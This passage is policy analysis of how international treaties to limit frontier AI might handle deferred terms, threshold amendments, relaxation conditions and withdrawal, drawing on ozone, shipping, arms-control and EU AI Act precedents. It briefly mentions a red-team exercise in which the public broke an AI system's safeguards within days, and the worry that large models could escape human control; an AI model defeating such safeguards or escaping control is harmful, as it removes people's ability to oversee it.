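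The last two columns compare these periods with the pace of AI, measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

| Deferred term | Clock starts | Agreed | Time taken | Doublings at 196 days each | Doublings at 89 days each |
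|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone: cuts in CFCs | March 1985 | September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | 5 | 10 |
| Pathogens: PABS annex | May 2025 | Planned for May 2027 | 2 years, if on time | 4 | 8 |
| Seabed: mining rules | July 2021 (Nauru's request) | Apparently not yet | 5 years 5 months so far | 10 | 22 |
| Climate: market rules | December 2015 | November 2021 | 5 years 11 months | 11 | 24 |

Even the fastest case took two and a half years, and the pathogen annex will still need sixty ratifications after it is adopted. The seabed wait is measured from Nauru's request because there was little urgency before then. Measured from the 1994 agreement, it has lasted 32 years.

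Over a two-year deferral, the time horizon would grow about 13-fold at the slower rate and nearly 300-fold at the faster one. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that a stricter version, which requires models to succeed 80 per cent of the time, doubles every 4.2 months, or about 50-fold over the same two years. None of these figures is a forecast. METR revised some recent values down by up to 20 per cent in March and considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its data can't show whether the trend continued through 2026.

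Even the slowest rate is a problem for a negotiation that lasts two years. The delegates would start by discussing one generation of models and end by setting a threshold for another that they had not seen at the start. A six-month deferral would span one to two doublings, which is much easier to allow for, but none of the four negotiations came close to finishing in six months.

### What applies in the meantime

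The parties therefore need to decide what rule applies while they talk. That choice also determines who gains if the talks drag on:

| Rule during the talks | Who gains from delay in a sharing agreement | Who gains from delay in a restraint agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Countries that would have to lend | Developers that want to go on training larger models |
| A freeze | Buyers whose existing chip deliveries must continue | Developers that are behind and may still catch up |
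| A provisional number | Lenders if it is lower than the likely final number, borrowers if it is higher | Developers whose plans fit under it |
| A default after a deadline | Lenders until the deadline, then whoever the default favours | Developers until the deadline, then whoever the default favours |

When no duty applies during the negotiation, as in the pathogen talks, a party that expects to owe something loses nothing by waiting. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced with Xi also have no interim rule, so American companies can keep extending their lead for as long as the two governments put off discussing what the guardrails are.

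A freeze favours those who are content with the status quo. In 1977 the countries that govern Antarctica urged their citizens not to look for or extract minerals there while governments negotiated mining rules. The talks produced an agreement in 1988, but Australia and France then turned against it, and in 1991 the governments agreed to ban mining. People who opposed mining had already benefited from fourteen years without it.

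In AI, a freeze would probably stop anyone from training a model with more compute than the largest so far. If the leading American company were eight months ahead of its Chinese rival, the rival could use the first eight months of the talks to catch up, and China would have no reason to hurry until it had. The American government would see its companies' lead shrink every month and would either press for a quick settlement or, more likely, refuse the freeze.

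A provisional number lets the parties set a limit other than today's level. The United States and the Soviet Union used one in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. The agreement did not limit warheads, so the Americans, who were already fitting several to each missile, kept adding them, and the Soviets later did the same. A provisional cap on training compute would similarly leave developers free to improve their models in other ways. It would also become looser as algorithms improved, so a developer that wanted a loose limit could get one by prolonging the negotiations.

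The fourth option is a default that takes effect if the talks fail by a set date, like the seabed rule. The date matters as much as the default. Suppose, for illustration, that the members of the lending scheme expect to settle on lending 2 per cent of their capacity, which would cost the lenders an average of 4 million dollars a month. If they don't agree within two years, a default of 3 per cent applies, at 6 million a month. The lenders would do best to stall for two years and settle on the last day, because they save 4 million for each month without an agreement, or 96 million in all. If they kept stalling after the deadline, they would pay 2 million a month more than under the expected settlement, and it would take another four years for that to cancel out their savings.

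The drafters could remove most of this gain by starting with a provisional duty. If members had to lend 1 per cent from the first day, stalling until the deadline would save the lenders 48 million instead of 96 million. At 2 per cent it would save them nothing, but borrowers who hoped for more would then have to persuade lenders who were satisfied with the provisional figure.

Negotiators can also choose a default that nobody likes. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), call this a penalty default, because it pushes the parties to write their own terms. The seabed rule fell short of this because it hurt only one side. If the talks failed, Nauru and its company could hope for approval, while governments that worried about the environment faced the prospect of mining without rules.

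For a restraint agreement between the United States and China, almost any fixed number would have the same fault, because one country would be closer to it than the other. A neutral panel could instead choose one of the two governments' final proposals, with no power to set a number in between, as in American baseball's salary arbitration. Each government would have a reason to propose a moderate number, because the panel would probably reject an extreme one. But both would have to accept in advance that they might be bound by the other's number, and governments willing to do that could probably have agreed on a threshold in the first place.

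## Changing or ending the terms after signature

A threshold that both governments accept will soon be out of date, and ordinary treaty law makes it hard to replace. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of that law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on training compute permits more capable models each year, so a state that likes the looser limit could keep it by rejecting any amendment.

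Drafters can let the parties change a number in a treaty without waiting for each of them to ratify the change, as the treaties on ozone and on shipping both do.

### Adjustments and amendments in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol has a fast procedure and a slow one. The parties can adjust the size and timing of cuts in a chemical that the treaty already controls, but to control a new chemical they have to amend the treaty. The current rules, in UNEP's *Article 2* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), take an adjustment through four steps:

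1. The parties assess the existing limits, using reports from expert panels.
2. The treaty's Secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN notifies every party of the decision. Six months later it binds all of them, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

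In London in June 1990, the parties used both procedures at the same meeting. They adjusted the limits on the main CFCs, which they had agreed to halve, so that production would end by 2000. They also adopted an amendment, printed in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), that added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and other CFCs. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment had to wait for enough countries to ratify it, which took until August 1992. Later meetings that used both procedures had similar results:

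| Meeting | Adjustments took effect after | Amendment took effect after |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | 27 months |

An amendment that has taken effect still binds only the countries that have ratified it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, on the gases that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, took effect in January 2019, but China ratified it only in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

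The parties seem to have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus. The record therefore shows that governments will accept a new limit without ratifying it, but not that they would obey one they had voted against. The possibility of a vote may still have helped the parties reach consensus, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain by holding out.

The voting rule has changed since 1987. The original text, also published by UNEP, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the largest users. The London Amendment replaced this requirement with the separate majorities. If an AI agreement weighted votes by computing power, the United States would probably have a veto and China would not, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips. If it instead required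 separate majorities from an American-led group and a Chinese-led group, each country could probably block a change, much as it could under consensus.

An AI agreement could copy this division between adjustment and amendment. The parties could adjust the number in a FLOP cap, but would need an amendment to replace training compute with a test score. This would let them keep the cap up to date, but they would have to use the slower amendment procedure when training compute no longer tracks danger at all. Drafters could avoid this by listing several indicators from the start and setting some thresholds so high that they have no effect. The parties could later bring one of these into use by adjusting its number.

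### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, once had an amendment procedure that hardly worked. An amendment to its early conventions took effect only after a given share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. As more countries joined, an amendment could need more acceptances than the original convention had needed. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) got enough acceptances. In 1974 governments had to adopt a new convention that included them.

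Under the 1974 convention, parties that do not object to a technical amendment are treated as accepting it. Once a two-thirds majority has adopted the amendment, it counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the IMO's safety committee chooses one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object in that time, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after acceptance, except for parties that have objected. The process generally takes 18 to 24 months.

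Under this procedure, a government that does nothing helps an amendment pass. Inaction helped to block amendments under the old rule, and most governments are slow to act. Opponents now have to organise before a deadline. If SOLAS has 168 parties, 57 of them must object to block an amendment, or fewer if they have very large fleets.

Opponents can also fight the adoption vote. In October 2025, IMO members were due to vote on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The charge would have taken effect by tacit acceptance. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

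Two years is also a long time for an AI limit. If a government proposes a new cap because the old one has become too loose, algorithms will keep improving while the change goes through:

| Procedure | Time from adoption to effect | Loosening if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Loosening if it grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | 8 months | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |
| Tacit acceptance | 18 to 24 months | 5 to 9 times | 15 to 36 times |
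| Amendment (London, 1990) | 25 months | 10 times | 42 times |

The six months' notice before an ozone meeting would add to that. The parties could reduce the problem by adopting a series of future limits in one decision. The London Amendment did this for methyl chloroform, limiting it to 70 per cent of its 1989 level from 1995, 30 per cent from 2000 and zero from 2005. It also required the parties to review in 1992 whether they could make these cuts faster.

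### The missile limits that caught drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows what can happen when members can change a threshold only by consensus. Seven Western governments set it up in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. They promise to follow common export guidelines, but the regime isn't a treaty. The guidelines are strictest for "Category I" systems, which are rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are to refuse nearly all exports of these systems. The 500-kilogram threshold was roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead.

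The founders had ballistic and cruise missiles in mind, but by the 2000s large drones met the same test. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms for more than 1,800 kilometres. It is slow, reusable and not built to deliver nuclear weapons, so the United States thought the trigger covered drones it shouldn't. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to several countries that wanted American ones. The 500-kilogram limit also excludes some dangerous weapons. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead weighs only about 50 kilograms.

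The United States proposed moving slower drones to the less restricted Category II, but the members had not agreed after more than two years of discussion. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. It relied on its "national discretion" under the guidelines, which leave each export decision to the exporting government.

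Later American governments went further. In January 2025 the Biden administration relaxed its policy on missile exports to close partners. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review exports of large military drones as it does those of crewed aircraft. This seems to be the latest major change in how the United States applies the rule to drones. The guidelines still contain the thresholds of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms, but the United States no longer treats them as a near-ban on selling the Reaper.

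An outdated limit can therefore lose its force even if nobody manages to change it. The consensus rule prevented members from loosening the text without everyone's agreement, but the most powerful member could still interpret it more loosely. If the United States and China had a compute cap that their companies considered obsolete, either government could similarly decide that a new kind of training didn't count as "training" under the agreement. Adjusting a limit by majority vote would at least give the other members some influence over the new rule.

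### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend that figure "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. This is tacit acceptance, as in shipping, but with a much shorter deadline.

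The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power by early December 2026. An internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. A regulation amending the Act took effect in July, but it didn't suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

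A fast procedure has not been enough to change the threshold. One reason may be that the Commission has to choose whether to raise or lower it. It could raise the threshold because developers now train many more models above $10^{25}$ FLOP than in 2023, when only a few leading models exceeded that figure. But a model trained today with slightly less compute than that may be more capable than any model of 2023, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

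Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models improve. A treaty that tries to keep models below a fixed level of danger would have to lower its threshold over time. Drafters who let a body update the threshold should therefore specify what the updates should keep constant.

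Bertuzzi describes the issue as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. A company that planned a training run to stay just under $10^{25}$ FLOP would have reason to complain if the threshold dropped halfway through. The Act also reduces the harm from an outdated threshold by letting the Commission designate a model below it and letting a developer above it argue that its model is an exception. Correcting a missed case or a false alarm then takes only a decision about one model.

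### Who can change the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft also separates technical changes from amendments. Its technical body can propose new definitions and inspection rules, and can order tests of models trained under the cap to check whether the thresholds need revision. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research for up to 30 days. Any change that lasts longer needs the approval of the American and Chinese governments.

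The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected an agreement to take one to two years to come into effect. If efficiency tripled each year in the meantime, the cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would by then be three to nine times looser than when it was drafted. To make up for this, the two governments would have to agree on a cut almost immediately and another every year. Since either could veto a cut, a country that wanted a looser cap could get one by refusing to agree.

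The drafters could reverse this by writing the cuts into the text. The cap could fall to a third of its level every January unless both governments voted to stop it. The governments would still disagree about whether a third was right, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, but the planned cuts would go ahead if they deadlocked.

Other countries would have much less protection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can amend the main text by consensus, and its amendments bind every party. Parties outside the Council may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. If Japan joined, the United States and China could lower the limit on its data centres without its consent. Japan could leave with 12 months' notice, but before leaving it would have to destroy its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making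 equipment or send them abroad.

### Would states accept this?

Governments may well refuse to sign an agreement that lets others tighten its limits. A parliament that ratifies a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP hasn't necessarily agreed to $10^{23}$, and the lower cap could make a company's next model illegal. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone accepted such a procedure, but they had substitutes for most of the chemicals they gave up.

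National courts may also refuse to enforce changes made after signature. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court treated the decision as a political commitment and doubted that Congress could have given an international body the power to make American law. However, Congress had consented in advance to tighter phase-out dates through the Clean Air Act, which requires the US environmental regulator to speed up its own schedule when the Protocol's schedule becomes stricter. An AI agreement could call for each party to pass a similar law before the agreement takes effect.

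An opt-out is the simplest safeguard, and it works reasonably well for shipping rules. If one country rejects a new rule on lifeboats, passengers on other countries' ships are still safer. But if the United States or China opted out of a compute cap, most of the benefit would be lost, and the other would probably opt out soon after. Drafters could limit the opt-out to a delay of a few months, or offer it only to countries without large data centres, but the countries that most want an opt-out then couldn't use it.

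A range fixed in the treaty gives parliaments a clearer idea of what they are accepting. The text might set the cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP and let a technical body lower it to as little as $10^{23}$. If efficiency tripled every year, that tenfold range would last just over two years before the parties needed an amendment. At sixfold growth, it would last about 15 months. The faster efficiency improves, the wider the range must be to last, and a wider range weakens the safeguard by giving the technical body more power.

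The parties could also let a body change the cap in only one direction. If a majority could tighten it but only consensus could loosen it, a change of government in one country wouldn't undo the agreement. But a body that could only tighten the cap couldn't respond if better defences made a higher one safe, and governments would hesitate to approve any cut they might later regret. A better version would let a majority tighten the cap for one year at a time, after which the old level would return unless the parties voted to renew the cut. Each renewal vote would give a government that had lost the first vote another chance to argue its case.

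### Why few treaties define success

Governments that are reluctant to accept a tighter limit will also want to know when it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in eight treaty regimes and found that none sets out particular criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly regulate how a single state may leave when the treaty's goal has not been met:

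| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave | States that gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | 15 years, extendable | 6 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until at least the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | None |
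| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Ozone treaties | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

The pattern makes sense for most of these subjects. Nobody expects biological weapons to become safe, so the convention against them needs no test for when states may start making them again. Most proposals to limit AI are different because their drafters hope that developers will eventually build more powerful systems safely. A company or government that gives up large gains in the meantime has good reason to ask what conditions would lift the limits.

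### Conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke calls the event that raises a compute cap a "relaxation condition" and grades seven approaches on four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition tracks actual reductions in risk, even if companies try to satisfy it by other means. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell when the condition is met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty it leaves to governments and how well similar conditions have worked before.

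| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
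| Agree on the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and some look generous. An absence of incidents gets "high" for verifiability, although people often disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Finke also points out that someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause incidents on purpose. A period without incidents with today's models is weak evidence that much more powerful ones would be safe.

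A global AI project would be easy to recognise, but if the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in force for everyone by staying out.

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only approach graded high for accuracy, but a test that accurate is hard to find. Finke describes testers who spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test could have lifted its limit because of a defence that was about to fail.

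The parties could instead ask a council of experts whether lifting the limit would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years. The council might give more weight to rogue AI than a government that worried mainly about unemployment, and some governments would be more cautious than the council. Finke expects such governments to see relying on the council as a loss of sovereignty, a concern he ranks second after accuracy.

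### Five years to agree on the way out

Finke recommends imposing the restrictions at once and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing them. The ozone treaties followed the reverse order. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

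This order has a clear advantage over the deferred triggers for pathogens and the seabed, because a duty applies while the parties negotiate. The parties would also see how the restrictions affected safety research before deciding what should end them.

The weak point is that the agreement would presumably expire after its five years if the parties couldn't agree on the extension either. A government that wanted to resume the race would only have to reject every proposed condition and decline the extension. Finke assumes the signatories would be China and the NATO countries, 33 states in all. If the extension needed approval from all of them, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing, it would fail almost half the time. He suggests the approval of a smaller group might be enough for the next phase, which would help if small countries refused but not if the United States or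 China did.

The New START treaty on nuclear weapons had a similar default. The United States and Russia extended it in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. It could be extended only once, and it lapsed in February 2026.

Letting an AI limit lapse wouldn't return the parties to where they started. Suppose the stock of chips doubled every year during the agreement, because companies could still use chips to serve customers, and efficiency improved by 50% each year. After five years, the largest possible training run would have 243 times as much effective compute as at the start. Companies would know the expiry date and could prepare for it.

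If the limit instead continued until everyone agreed to lift it, a government that wanted a permanent limit would have the same reason to reject every condition. A compromise would be to raise the cap by a modest, fixed factor each year after the fifth, until the parties agreed on something else. Stalling would then let the cap rise slowly, which would give neither the governments that wanted a permanent halt nor those that wanted to race everything they wanted.

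### Four months' notice

The plan would also let a single state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. A state that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free of the agreement when the data centre was ready. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

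The calculation assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run, so it doesn't fit a lower cap. A thousand H100s can reach the MIRI draft's cap in about 12 days, and an outsider could put them in an existing building. Four months would then be too slow for Finke's purpose.

The MIRI draft requires three times as much notice so that the other members have time to make sure a departing state can't train a dangerous model afterwards. For the same reason, the state has to give up its chips before it leaves. The two periods are meant to address different dangers. A short notice period is better if the main danger is an outsider catching up, and a long one is better if it is a large member breaking away. Under a four-month rule, every other member could also give notice the day after the first one did, and the agreement might end in about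 four months.

### The naval escalator clause

A treaty can let a party that fears an outsider exceed a limit instead of withdrawing. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21, the "escalator clause", let a party exceed a limit if it judged that new construction by an outside power materially affected its national security. It had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why. They could then make proportionate increases in the same class of ship. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

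The treaty that Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington treaty failed to agree to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. This trigger was precise and needed no judgement, and the limit rose when Japan didn't agree.

The 35,000-ton limit on battleships had an open trigger. A party could exceed it if an outsider built something larger and the party considered its own security affected. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was keeping to the limit, and Japan refused to give any information. They invoked the clause and in June raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They were right that Japan was building a larger ship but badly underestimated its size. Japan was secretly building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

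An AI agreement could similarly allow members to train models up to the size of the largest model outside the agreement. This would keep members from withdrawing when that was their only other option, while still holding them to a common limit. They would need good intelligence about the outsider, or a rule for what they could infer if it refused to answer.

Whether escalation makes sense depends on the danger. Matching a rival's model may restore the balance if a government fears that the rival will gain a military advantage, but it only adds to the risk if the government fears that a model of that size could escape human control. A drafter worried about loss of control would do better to respond to an outsider's training run with sanctions, which the MIRI draft prescribes before force.

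### What treaty law adds

Most withdrawal clauses in arms treaties are open triggers that the departing state applies for itself. That state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States used this wording to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia could do little to stop it.

Even a notice period can lead to disputes. North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it ran out. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day. Many governments have never recognised that withdrawal. An AI agreement could prevent the same dispute by stating that a suspended notice period must restart in full.

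A state may still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can always end a treaty if they all agree. Without a withdrawal clause, a state may leave on its own only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

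A state can also argue that circumstances have changed. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform the remaining duties. Courts rarely accept the argument. Hungary tried it in a dispute over a dam project on the Danube, citing the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that these changes were not enough.

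Finke thinks the rule might apply to an AI agreement if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the members would have trouble showing that they hadn't foreseen this, because negotiators would almost certainly have discussed it. A government that wants the right to leave if an outsider catches up should therefore insist on writing that right into the agreement.
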